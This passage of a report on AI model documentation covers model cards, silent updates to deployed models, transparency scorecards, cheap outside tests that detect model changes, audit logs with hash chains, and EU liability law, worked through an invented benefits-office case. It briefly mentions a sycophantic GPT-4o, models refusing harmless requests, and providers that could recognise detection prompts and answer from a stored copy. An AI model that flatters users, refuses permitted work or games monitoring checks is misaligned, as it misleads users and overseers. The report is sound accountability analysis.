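None of this gives the benefits office a right to a model card, because its model is not general-purpose. Even if the vendor had built it on a general-purpose model, the vendor would be entitled to the information, not the office. From December 2027, Article 13 of the AI Act will require vendors of high-risk systems to supply instructions for use that cover the intended purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks and human oversight measures. These instructions are the closest thing to a compulsory model card with a section on review, although they do not have to include a measured detection rate.

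#### State and federal rules in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report can be part of a model card or system card, and must include the release date, intended uses, restrictions on use and a way to contact the developer. The largest developers must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law leaves them much of the decision about when a modification is substantial enough for a new report, but they must explain how they decide.

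New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is due to apply from 1 January 2027. Amendments have made it similar to the Californian law. Both laws target a handful of very large developers, and a benefits model would fall far below their thresholds.

American health-software rules come closer to what the office needs. The federal HTI-1 rule requires developers of certified health-record software to give users access to information about the predictive tools they supply, including excluded uses, test results and the tool's intended role in a decision, such as informing a clinician's judgement or replacing it. In December 2025, the US health department proposed removing these "model card" requirements, so a hospital should check whether they still apply before relying on them.

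### Cards written by language models

Language models could reduce the work of writing cards and revising them for every new version. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer tried this with the 48 models whose cards they had sorted into the template. They gave a language model the papers, configuration files and other material published with each model, and asked it to write a complete card. Two other language models then checked every section against its sources, and a third settled disagreements.

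The checkers found no errors in 26 of the 48 cards. Each of the other 22 had between one and three faulty sections out of 34. About 60 per cent of the errors were statements that did not match the cited source, such as a wrong dataset size, and another 23 per cent were guesses that the sources did not support. The researchers did not verify these judgements by hand, so the true number of errors could be higher or lower.

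An automatically generated card can be wrong even when it reproduces its source correctly. In one of the errors, the card for a speech-recognition model listed 80 audio channels, citing the accompanying paper, but the model's configuration file listed 128. A human writer who relied on the paper alone would make the same mistake.

Filling gaps in a model card from other models' cards is riskier. *AdaQE-CG* (Zhang, Sattari and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that first searches a model's paper and web page. If fields such as intended use or limitations are still empty, it writes entries based on the cards of similar models. It never copies names or contact details from those cards, and it marks the additions in the published example. But that example includes a licence taken from similar cards, even though similar models can have different licences.

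Language models rated cards written by language models about as highly as human-written ones, or slightly higher. Two groups of human judges preferred the human-written cards, with average scores of 3.98 against 3.74 in one group and 3.50 against 3.32 in the other, on a scale of 1 to 5. The difference is small, but it suggests that an organisation should not rely only on language models to judge cards that language models wrote.

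Newer models will probably copy figures more accurately than the ones in these experiments, but they still can't supply a detection rate that an office never measured. Software could safely take the version number, threshold and monthly counts directly from the office's records, and leave a field blank when it finds no source. An empty field at least shows the service manager that something is missing. If the software copied from the cards of similar tools instead, it might add a reassuring statement that a trained member of staff reviews every application, which would be false for 9,000 of the 10,000 applications each month.

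## When documentation no longer matches the running model

Model 1.1 takes over all the benefits office's applications on 1 June. The change log entry lists the model card among the documents to update but doesn't say who should update it. The analyst waits for new figures from the vendor, while the vendor assumes the office will revise the card because most of the results in it come from the office, so in July the card still describes model 1.0.

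| | Card (model 1.0) | Model 1.1 in use |
|---|---|---|
| Share of flags that are right | 60% | 70% |
| Share of real problems found | 75% | 70% |
| Wrong flags left after review, per month | 160 | 96 |
| Missed problems after review, per month | 260 | 296 |

The last two figures for model 1.1 depend on reviewers being as careful as before. They may be less careful and reject too many flags, because the card leads them to expect 40 per cent to be wrong when only 30 per cent are.

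The mistake about missed problems is more serious. If a second check of July's flags shows that 560 were right, a service manager who trusts the card would assume that these were 75 per cent of all real problems. That would put the total at about 747, of which the model missed about 187. The manager would conclude that missed problems had fallen from 200 to about 187, when they had actually risen to 240.

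### How a correct card goes out of date

The card was entirely accurate in April. The simplest way for a card to become wrong is for the model to change while its name stays the same. An *alias* is a model name whose underlying version the provider can replace. If the office's software requests "the current flagging model" from the vendor, it gets model 1.0 in May and model 1.1 in June without any action by the office.

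DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has offered a model under the name deepseek-chat since May 2024. Abraham and Bucknall counted ten documented releases behind that name over nineteen months, so a card for any one of them would have stayed current for about two months on average. Developers could keep up by reading DeepSeek's public release notes, which listed the changes. An alias like this also benefits customers, who get improvements without changing their own software.

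Asking for a fixed snapshot prevents this kind of drift, but the system can still change around the weights, for example through a new threshold or system prompt. Some of these changes are accidents, so nobody can announce them when they happen. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) mentions infrastructure bugs that worsened the answers of Anthropic's Claude models in 2025. The bugs affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks.

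The same model can also behave differently depending on which company runs it. Many customers use a model through a hosting company instead of its developer. Abraham and Bucknall found that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own service does not have. Hosts may also reduce running costs by storing a model's weights less precisely, called quantisation, which can affect its answers. Together AI discloses the precision at which it runs OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, but Groq, which runs the same model, does not. The developer's test results may not hold for either host.

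Hosts also retire models on their own schedules. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it for another 143 days, until 10 September. A customer who found a fault in that period might have struggled to find anyone still maintaining the documentation.

### The Silent Updates Scorecard

An outdated card does less damage if readers can find out that something has changed. Abraham and Bucknall call a change in a deployed system's behaviour a *silent update* if the provider does not publicly tie it to a named version and date. By this definition, the documented releases of deepseek-chat were not silent, even though the name did not indicate them.

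The Silent Updates Scorecard measures how much AI companies disclose about model changes. It covers nine developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts. One person scored the developers on 29 questions about version names, change logs, chatbots, the retirement of old models, safety tests, reproducibility and outside monitoring, and scored the hosts on four separate questions. The scores are based on public documents and ordinary use of the companies' APIs, the interfaces through which software calls a model. The evidence includes more than 270 entries, some of them archived copies of web pages that had since changed.

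The developers averaged 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4 per cent. OpenAI had the most points with 23, and Meta the fewest with 8. The questions about chatbots did not apply to Cohere, so it was scored out of 35, and its 22 points put it slightly ahead of OpenAI in percentage terms.

| What the developer does | Developers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Gives its models versioned or dated names | 9 |
| Has a public change log or release notes | 8 |
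| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documents a way to ask for a fixed snapshot | 5 |
| Describes changes in behaviour version by version | 3 or 4 |
| Publishes which snapshot each alias currently stands for | 2 |
| Points out safety-relevant changes in its change log | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot that it tested | 1, in part |
| Lets outsiders match the model they are using to its safety tests | 0 |

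The entry is uncertain because the paper has "four" in the sentence but a score of three out of nine beside it. With either figure, change logs cover new models and prices much better than changes to a model that customers already use. An office that relied on such a log would learn about a launch but might not learn that its existing model had started refusing more requests.

OpenAI tested GPT-5 thoroughly and published a 40-page system card with safety scores for several variants, under names such as gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. Developers who use the API can request a dated snapshot, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. But the card does not specify which snapshot produced the scores, so an auditor cannot tell whether they apply to the model a customer is using.

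Anthropic came closest to closing the gap between documentation and the running model. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the company ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot, which customers can request by a fixed name. However, some results for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. Using the highest score is a sensible precaution when assessing how dangerous a model could be, but that score may come from a version that no customer can use.

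When the API returns a snapshot's name with an answer, customers have to take the provider's word for it. Outsiders cannot check that the weights, system prompt and filters behind that name are the ones covered by the safety report. Chatbot users get even less information, because none of the seven developers with a chatbot disclose which dated snapshot it runs on.

Terms of service may also limit outsiders who want to run their own tests. Abraham and Bucknall conclude that six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking. Cohere's terms do so explicitly, while the other five restrict use of their services for competing products, which could plausibly extend to benchmarking. Counting these five may be too strict for this report, since a benefits office that tests a model it pays for is hardly a competitor. A university or a rival company would have more reason to worry about these terms.

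Six of the seven hosts met three of the four criteria, and Fireworks AI met two. Only Together AI disclosed the numerical precision of its models.

The Scorecard's main weakness is that it depends on a single rater. A co-author checked whether the evidence justified each score, but did not score the companies independently. The Scorecard also measures only what outsiders can see. A company with a score of zero for matching models to tests may have excellent internal records, and Meta may have scored low partly because its API was not fully open during the study.

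### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A larger study supports the finding that having a change log is a low bar. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, from training data to whistleblower protection. All 13 got the point for a change log, including xAI and Midjourney, which each scored 14 out of 100 overall. Six had no public protocol for versioning and retiring models: Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. Wan and colleagues warn that these companies' customers may struggle to tell what a new release changes or whether they are using the right version.

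The Index was scored more rigorously than the Scorecard. Two people scored each item independently and agreed 89.4 per cent of the time, and companies could respond to a draft. But only a few of the Index's indicators cover updates, so it cannot show whether a change log describes changes in a model's behaviour.

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. The drop exaggerates the decline in openness, because 55 of the indicators were new, only nine were unchanged, and some of the revised ones were stricter. But some companies did stop publishing information. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed the computing power, energy and emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

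### Detecting a change from outside

Customers who cannot rely on a provider's change log can test the model themselves by repeating the same questions and comparing the answers. *ChatLog* (2023) did this with ChatGPT, repeating questions from 21 benchmarks daily or monthly.

#### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

The best-known early example is a study whose results can be misread. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the current version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones falls from 84 per cent in March to 51 per cent in June, while GPT-3.5 gets much better at the same task.

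In the version of the study that first drew attention, all 500 test numbers were prime, according to TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities* (2023). The March model almost always guessed "prime" and the June model almost always guessed "composite", so a change of guess looked like a loss of skill, and many people took the study as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. When critics tried 500 composite numbers, the decline disappeared. The later figure of 51 per cent is also about what a model would score by always giving the same answer to an even mix of primes and composites.

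The critics were the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Their essay in AI as Normal Technology, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, distinguishes a model's capability from its behaviour, because a model may be able to do something but not do it when given a particular prompt. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) found no evidence that GPT-4 had lost capabilities, but agreed that its behaviour had changed and that users needed slightly different prompts to get the same results.

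In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, the computer scientist Vishal Misra describes how developers who build on a model come to trust a certain behaviour, which then changes without their knowledge and makes the whole application misbehave. Willison (2023) suggested that the lack of release notes might be the biggest part of the story.

The office could make the same mistake with its own test. Model 1.1 would look worse than model 1.0 on a test set containing only applications with a real problem, and better on a set with none, so the set needs both kinds of application.

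#### Comparing answers and probabilities

A language model's answers vary even when nothing has changed, so a single different answer is weak evidence that the model has changed. Statistical methods compare many answers from two dates to check whether they differ more than chance would explain. Repeating this every hour becomes expensive. One project that ran a set of benchmarks four times a day on five models stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

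Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, developed a much cheaper test. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before choosing each token, a model calculates a probability for every possible one, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest of these probabilities. They contain far more information than the chosen token alone. The test works as follows:

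1. Send the single letter "x" several times, ask for one token in reply, and save the log probabilities.
2. Do the same at a later date.
3. Calculate the average log probability of each token on each date, and then the average size of the differences. If three tokens have shifted by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, the result is 0.2.
4. Mix the replies from both dates, split them at random into two groups and calculate the same figure. Repeat this many times. If random splits hardly ever produce a difference as large as the real one, the model has probably changed.

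To compare methods, the researchers made 290 altered versions of five small open models, some with only very slight changes. The table's last column shows the probability that a method gives a higher alarm score to an altered model than to an unaltered one, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

| Method | What it sends | Cost of hourly checks for a year | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated exam | 100 algebra questions | $332 | 0.88 |
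| Comparison of written answers | 25 prompts | $146 | 0.67 |
| Log probability tracking | One letter | $0.14 | 0.92 |

They then monitored 189 endpoints, each a particular model served by a particular provider, for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, a little less than one per endpoint per year. OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models whose weights anyone can download (open-weight models), which customers might expect to be the most stable. However, companies that host open-weight models also ran most of the endpoints in the study.

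No provider confirmed any of the changes. The researchers contacted some providers about the earlier cases. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI would not share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. At least one of the 37 changes was probably trivial, because the tokens' text changed but their probabilities did not.

#### Inputs on the border

Only 23 per cent of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log probabilities. For the rest, *Token-Efficient Change Detection* describes a method that needs only the model's answers. It uses the temperature setting, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At temperature zero, a model should always pick the most probable token, so most inputs produce the same first token every time. For a few inputs, two tokens are almost exactly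 tied, and the answer switches between them. Chauvin and colleagues call these *border inputs*.

At a border input, the model's top tokens are so nearly tied that a tiny change in the weights is enough to tip it towards one of them. As the temperature approaches zero, the signal from a small change provably fades to nothing at ordinary inputs, but at border inputs it grows without limit relative to the noise.

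One test for model changes uses border inputs, which can produce different answers when sent repeatedly to the same model. To find them, the test sends short random inputs three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. It then samples up to five of these inputs 50 times each as a reference. A later check needs only three samples of each. If an unchanged model picks between two tokens with equal probability, it will give the same token three times in a row a quarter of the time. With five such inputs, this would happen for all five in only about one in 1,000 checks, so if it does, the model has almost certainly changed.

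The researchers checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's change log directly confirms one of them, showing that on 29 January 2026 the company began redirecting requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different, 14-billion-parameter model. Hourly checks would cost about 52 cents per endpoint per year, so cost is no longer a good reason for a large customer to skip them.

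#### What a detector cannot tell

Neither method can identify what changed or whether it matters, so an alarm is a reason to run a fuller test. New hardware might set off the alarm just as new weights would. Both methods use only the first token, so they might miss a change by the provider that made all answers shorter.

Providers could also recognise the test prompts and answer them from a stored copy, although they would risk serious embarrassment if anyone found out. A provider can also make checks harder without meaning to. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models when customers used them through OpenRouter, which makes one-token checks more expensive.

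The benefits office has an easier task because its model returns a score instead of text, and the same input should always get the same score. The office could send the model the same 200 invented applications every week and compare the scores and flags with last week's. It would need to compare both because a new threshold would change only the flags. Models 1.0 and 1.1 give different flags for 4 per cent of applications, so if the invented ones resembled real ones, about eight flags would change, and the probability that none would change is about 0.03 per cent. The test would miss a fault in the housing register, though, because the invented applications would come with fixed register entries.

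### Derived models and inherited cards

Open-weight models raise a further problem because anyone can adapt them. Suppose a second benefits office gets permission to train model 1.1 further on its own applications and keeps the original card. The card's figure of 70 per cent comes from testing the old weights on another office's applicants. The description of the original training data is still correct but now covers only part of the data, and the second office needs to rerun all the tests.

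Laufer and colleagues found that a derived model's card on Hugging Face is on average about half as long as the card of the model it came from. About 30 per cent of derived models have cards whose wording suggests that software generated the card. A short card can be adequate if it links to the original and describes what changed, but the study measured length and wording, so it does not show how many cards do this.

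Restrictions can also disappear when a model is adapted. In about 15 per cent of the pairs that Laufer and colleagues examined, the derived model had a different licence from its parent, often a more permissive one. Google's Gemma licence, for example, bans certain uses and requires developers to pass on its terms. Models derived from Gemma most often switch to the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, neither of which contains such provisions. Someone who reads only the derived model's card could wrongly conclude that the original developer allows a prohibited use.

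A model can also acquire behaviour from a model outside its recorded lineage. Developers often train a model on text generated by another model, or on another model's judgements of its answers. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face. All but two had a model card, though more popular models did not have better safety documentation. The cards rarely disclosed the influence of other models in any standard way, a gap the paper calls "hidden heritage". Without that disclosure, a user who notices that a model refuses harmless requests cannot tell whether the behaviour came from its developer or from an earlier model.

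A proposed safety card would list the models and synthetic data that shaped a new model. This would help developers who want to be open, but those who leave the limitations section empty today might also leave out this list. A simpler first step would be to mark every result on a derived model's card as either "inherited" or "measured again".

### Keeping documents up to date

#### Why providers want flexibility

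Providers have some good reasons for changing models quickly and quietly. They may need to block a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) within hours, and a detailed announcement could help attackers. They also change hardware and software to make models faster or cheaper, and keeping every old snapshot available uses computing capacity. Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to resist fixed disclosure rules because these would add compliance costs, expose them to more audits and reduce flexibility. They also point out that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal rules on disclosing changes.

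These reasons justify leaving out some details or publishing them later, but they are much weaker reasons for hiding that a change happened. A notice such as "Safety filter changed on 14 March" would be of little use to an attacker, but the office would know from it when to repeat its tests.

#### Content hashes

A *content hash* is a short code that software calculates from a file. Changing even one character of the file will almost certainly change the code. Replicate, one of the seven hosts in the Scorecard, identifies each deployed model by a content hash and keeps old versions available. An evaluator who records the hash can later check whether the model is identical to the one they tested. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing equivalent at any other company, but Replicate's system shows that this approach is practical.

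A hash covers only the files that go into it, so the vendor could combine the model file, threshold and other settings into one package and print the package's hash on the card. Every morning, the office's software would compare the card's hash with the running system's and send a warning if they differed. In the invented case, the analyst would have received this warning on 1 June.

The office would still have to trust the vendor to report the hash honestly. Cryptographic methods can prove which model produced an answer, but *Log Probability Tracking* cites one that needs several minutes per proof for a fairly small language model. An alternative takes less computation but needs the provider's cooperation. For a benefits office, a contract and the weekly test applications are probably enough.

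#### Blocking a release until the card is ready

The vendor's release software could block the replacement of model 1.0 until someone has approved a card for model 1.1. This is the most direct remedy because it would prevent planned releases from causing a mismatch. But someone in a hurry could meet the requirement by changing "1.0" to "1.1" and leaving the old results in place. The card would then be worse than before, since readers could no longer tell from the version number that it was out of date. Each result therefore needs to be labeled with the model version tested and the test date.

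Some results also cannot be available on release day. Reviewers have to work with model 1.1 for a while before anyone knows how well they catch its errors. For these lines, the release rule should accept "not yet measured" with a deadline for measuring them.

A rule that documentation must be updated before a model changes needs an exception for emergencies. When OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt late at night to make the model less sycophantic, waiting for a revised system card would have kept the sycophantic version running longer. The office could allow an emergency change with a one-line notice and require the full update within, say, two working days.

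#### Expiry dates

An expiry date on each result catches unannounced changes that a release rule misses, such as a housing register becoming less reliable. When a result expires, someone has to measure it again, even if nothing seems to have changed. The expiry date should depend on how quickly the result is likely to change and how much work it takes to replace. Repeating the check of 450 unflagged applications takes more than 110 hours, so monthly checks would be excessive.

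An expired test result could be marked "expired" on the card and sent to the service manager, who would have to arrange a new test or record why the old figure is still good enough. The expiry should not switch the model off automatically, because the office would then have 10,000 applications a month and no plan for handling them.

#### Named owners

Warnings and expiry dates are useless if nobody has to act on them. Each line of the card needs one owner, preferably the person who already has the information. A revised card for model 1.1 could look like this on release day:

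| Line | Entry on 1 June | Owner | Due again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version, hash and threshold | Model 1.1; hash of the full package; 0.60 | Vendor's support lead | Every release |
| Share of flags that are right | About 70 per cent (model 1.1, April test) | Analyst | 1 September |
| Share of real problems found | About 70 per cent (model 1.1, April test) | Analyst | 1 October |
| Results for recent movers | 24 per cent of flags right (model 1.0, March); not yet measured for model 1.1 | Analyst | 1 September |
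| Wrong flags that reviewers reject | About 60 per cent (model 1.0, March); not yet measured for model 1.1 | Analyst | 1 September |
| Whole card | Approved for use with model 1.1 | Service manager | Every release |

The October date gives the office time to pool four months of its random checks, or 800 applications. Even with that many, the estimate would range from roughly 140 to 340 missed problems a month. The card should include that range, because a new figure of 70 per cent on its own would look too certain. The old figures for recent movers and for the review stay on the card because they are the best available. They are labelled to warn reviewers that they may be out of date, because the model was retrained to reduce wrong flags caused by old addresses.

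## Tracing a contested decision through the records

Suppose a second benefits office buys the same model and copies the first office's process and records. It switches from model 1.0 to model 1.1 on 10 March of the following year, refuses an application on 20 March, and updates its model card on 2 May. The applicant complains on 8 June, and an appeals officer has to find out what happened and who was responsible.

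### The June complaint

The officer starts with the application number on the refusal letter and works back from the single case to the model.

| Record | What the appeals officer finds |
|---|---|
| Log entry | Model 1.1 flagged application 0655 for an address mismatch, with a score of 0.66 against a threshold of 0.60. Reviewer R12 upheld the flag after four minutes and refused the claim. R12 opened the application form but not the tenancy agreement, which the applicant had uploaded on 18 March |
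| Stored input | A housing register extract of 1 March with the applicant's previous address |
| Snapshot | The vendor still has model 1.1 under the identifier in the log. Given the stored input, it produces 0.66 again |
| Change log | Model 1.1 took over all applications on 10 March. Only the weights changed. The test used the first office's applications |
| Model card in force on 20 March | It still described model 1.0, and warned that only 24 per cent of flags for recent movers were right |
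| Datasheet | The 1,450 new training examples all came from the first office, which gets weekly updates of its housing register. The second office gets monthly ones |
| Responsibility table and training record | R12 had completed the training and could reject a flag without anyone's approval. The office allowed six minutes per flag |
| Approval | The vendor's product manager approved the version. The second office's service manager approved its use without a local test |

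The officer has to find the card that was in force on 20 March. Anyone who opens the current card in June will see the 2 May version and may assume that R12 had the figures for model 1.1. Each version therefore needs a start date and an end date, and the office has to keep old versions.

With the snapshot and the stored input, the officer can also test explanations for the flag. If the vendor replaces the old address with the new one, model 1.1 scores the application at 0.31, too low for a flag, so the out-of-date address was decisive. Model 1.0 scores the original input at 0.64, so it would have flagged the application too. Without that second test, the officer might have blamed the new model because the refusal came ten days after the switch.

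The outdated card was a fault, but it probably did no harm here, since its warning about recent movers should have made R12 more careful. The refusal resulted from an old register entry, an unopened document and a six-minute limit on a check that takes 15 minutes. R12, who used only four of the six minutes, is partly responsible, and so is the manager who set the limit. The office can now pay the claim, explain the error to the applicant and get the register corrected.

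### The same complaint in November

If the office keeps log entries for only six months, the AI Act's minimum for automatic logs, it can delete this entry on 20 September. An applicant who complains on 15 November can still win, because the tenancy agreement is in her case file, but the office can no longer explain the refusal. Her current file has the new address and raises no flag, so the officer might wrongly conclude that the model played no part in the refusal.

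The change log still shows that model 1.1 was in use on 20 March. That identifies the model that scored her application only because this office switched all its applications at once. If it had started with a tenth of them, as the first office did, either model could have scored it.

A complaint should also stop the deletion of every record connected with it. Otherwise an appeal that began in June and was still open in October would lose its main evidence halfway through.

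| Missing record | What nobody can establish |
|---|---|
| Log entry | Whether the model flagged the application, and what the reviewer did about it |
| Stored input | Whether the model misjudged correct data or received wrong data |
| Snapshot | Whether the score is reproducible, and what would have changed it |
| Change log | Whether a recent change caused the flag, and which other cases it affected |
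| Model card in force | What the office and its reviewers knew about the model's errors at the time |
| Datasheet | Whether the training data resembled this office's applicants |
| Responsibility table and training record | Whether the reviewer had the authority and preparation to decide differently |
| Approval | Who accepted the new version's known weaknesses, and on what evidence |

### Showing that nobody altered the log

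An applicant may reasonably suspect that the office rewrote its log after she complained. A *hash chain* makes such rewriting detectable. The software calculates each entry's hash from the entry itself and the previous entry's hash, so changing one entry changes its hash and every later one.

A reader can check a toy version by hand. Each entry is the application number followed by 1 if the reviewer upheld the flag or 0 if the reviewer rejected it. The new code is the last three digits of the sum of 31 times the previous code and the entry's number. The chain starts from 100.

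| Entry | Calculation | Code | Code if someone changes 0655 to "rejected" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0654, rejected | 31 × 100 + 6540 = 9640 | 640 | 640 |
| 0655, upheld | 31 × 640 + 6551 = 26391 | 391 | 390 |
| 0656, rejected | 31 × 391 + 6560 = 18681 | 681 | 650 |

If someone changes only the entry for 0655, its stored code of 391 no longer fits. A person with full access could recalculate that code and all the later ones, and the log would look consistent again. The office can guard against this by sending the last code to an outsider, such as an ombudsman, every evening. The ombudsman received 681 on 20 March, so a log that now produces 650 must have changed. The toy version has only 1,000 possible codes, so a false entry that fits is easy to find. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find one.

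A hash chain cannot prove that an entry was true when someone wrote it. If R12 had typed "tenancy agreement checked" without opening the document, the chain would preserve the false statement. The chain also cannot reveal a decision that nobody logged, and anyone with full access can still change entries made since the last code was sent out. Fields that software fills in are harder for a reviewer to falsify, but software also produces errors, as Allegheny County found when its screens displayed wrong scores.

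Removing an old entry would break the chain, so the office can store the entries separately and put only their hashes in the chain. It calculates each hash with a random number so that nobody can guess the entry's contents. When an entry is due for deletion, the office deletes it and its random number but keeps the hash. In November, the chain would then show that an entry had existed, but not what it contained.

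### Who can demand the records

#### The applicant

EU data protection law lets the applicant ask for a copy of the personal data the office holds about her, including the data in the log entry. It also restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Where the law allows such a decision, the person affected can generally ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

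The office would reply that R12 made the decision, so these extra rights do not apply. That argument may fail, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if whoever receives it relies on it heavily. The log helps to show how heavily a reviewer relied on the score. A reviewer who spent four minutes on the case and opened the application form was more than a formality, while a two-second click suggests that the reviewer simply accepted the model's output.

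In 2025 the court ruled on what explanations must contain, in the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that people are entitled to an intelligible account of how the system actually used their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. It said an explanation could describe how far different data would have changed the result. The second office could tell its applicant that the model would not have flagged her if the register had contained her new address.

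People can use these rights only if they know that software was involved. The British Home Office has a tool that summarises asylum interviews for the staff who decide claims. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion commissioned by the campaign group Open Rights Group, concludes that applicants do not learn about the tool and never see the summary, so they can't correct it. In the pilot, 9 per cent of the summaries were inaccurate. The opinion relies on public information, so the Home Office may have safeguards that it hasn't published.

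Freedom of information requests cannot replace access to a person's own log entry. Privacy International's *ICO complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025) has 20 annexes, but most are manuals, training guides and blank forms. A migrant could not use them to find out what an official did in her case.

#### Regulators and auditors

Data protection authorities can order an organisation to hand over information. The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. According to Osborne Clarke, these include malfunctions that lead, even indirectly, to breaches of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights. A series of wrongful refusals might therefore qualify even if nobody was physically hurt.

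External auditors usually have no right of access unless a law or a contract gives them one. The office should therefore have a clause in its contract that lets an auditor of its choice test the vendor's snapshots. Internal auditors can see far more, including versions that the vendor has not released. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, proposed a framework for internal audits during development, while there is still time to stop a release. It has five stages:

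- Scoping: auditors examine the intended use and its likely social effects.
- Mapping: they identify the people involved and how the system could fail.
- Artifact collection: they gather the documents, including model cards and datasheets, and check for gaps.
- Testing: they try to make the system fail and rank the risks.
- Reflection: they compare the results with the organisation's principles and agree on a plan to fix problems.

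The documents go into a *design history file*, an idea borrowed from medical devices. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors may share their employer's interests, and intend these audits to complement external ones.

The same auditors could practise tracing decisions by picking 20 at random every quarter and trying to find all eight records for each. If four traces fail because nobody stored the input, the office can fix the fault before an applicant needs that record.

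### Product liability in the EU

Courts will soon be able to demand more evidence from software companies in some cases. The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) revises the rules that make manufacturers pay for damage caused by their defective products, even if the manufacturers were not careless. It explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product.

A claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within the limits of what is necessary and proportionate. The defendant may have to compile new documents from existing data, but the court can protect trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if the defendant does not disclose the evidence or if the product lacks a logging function that the law requires. It must also presume a defect or a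 causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but proving it would be excessively difficult, for instance because the system is complex. The defendant can rebut all these presumptions.

The directive also affects how a vendor should think about its change log and model card:

- A manufacturer normally escapes liability if the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It cannot use this defence if the cause was a software update under its control, or the lack of an update needed for safety.
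- A better version does not by itself prove that the earlier one was defective. A vendor therefore has less reason to fear an honest entry under "what got better".
- Warnings cannot make a defective product safe, so a long list of excluded uses on a model card won't protect the vendor.

The refused applicant could not use these rules to claim for the lost payment alone. They cover death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and the loss of data not used professionally, but not financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy on their own. The rules matter much more for a model that reads medical scans, but even then a defendant only has to disclose evidence it has. If a patient sues the vendor but the hospital keeps the decision log, national law determines whether she can get it.

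Claimants have three years to sue from when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. The right to compensation generally ends ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. A hospital that deletes its logs after six months could therefore lose the evidence years before a claim.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. It covers products that go on the market after 8 December 2026, a date corrected from 9 December, as the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains. Older products remain under the previous rules, but if an update substantially modifies one, it counts as a new product from the day of the change. The date in a change log could therefore determine which law applies.

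Many countries will probably be late. In late summer, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with draft laws. Germany's parliament has since passed its law, which the government published on 27 October. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria still had only a ministry's draft on 4 December. National rules on disclosure will also differ, since some countries are writing new provisions and others are relying on existing court procedures.

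A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who had to prove fault, including by giving them access to evidence about high-risk systems, but the Commission withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the resulting gaps. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that MEPs disagree about bringing such rules back. For now, the benefits applicant has to rely on her appeal, data protection law and whatever national law offers.

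### How mock jurors judge radiologists who disagree with an AI

Records that help an applicant can also harm the person who made the decision. Experiments with hypothetical lawsuits against radiologists suggest that a radiologist who misses something looks worse if an AI system found it.

The first of these studies involved more than 1,300 members of the public and two invented cases, a missed brain bleed and a missed abnormality in the chest. The researchers randomly varied whether an AI had been used, whether it had found the problem and whether participants learned its error rates. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives these results for the brain bleed:

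| What participants read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist missed the bleed without using AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and participants learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found it, but the radiologist did not | Almost 75% |

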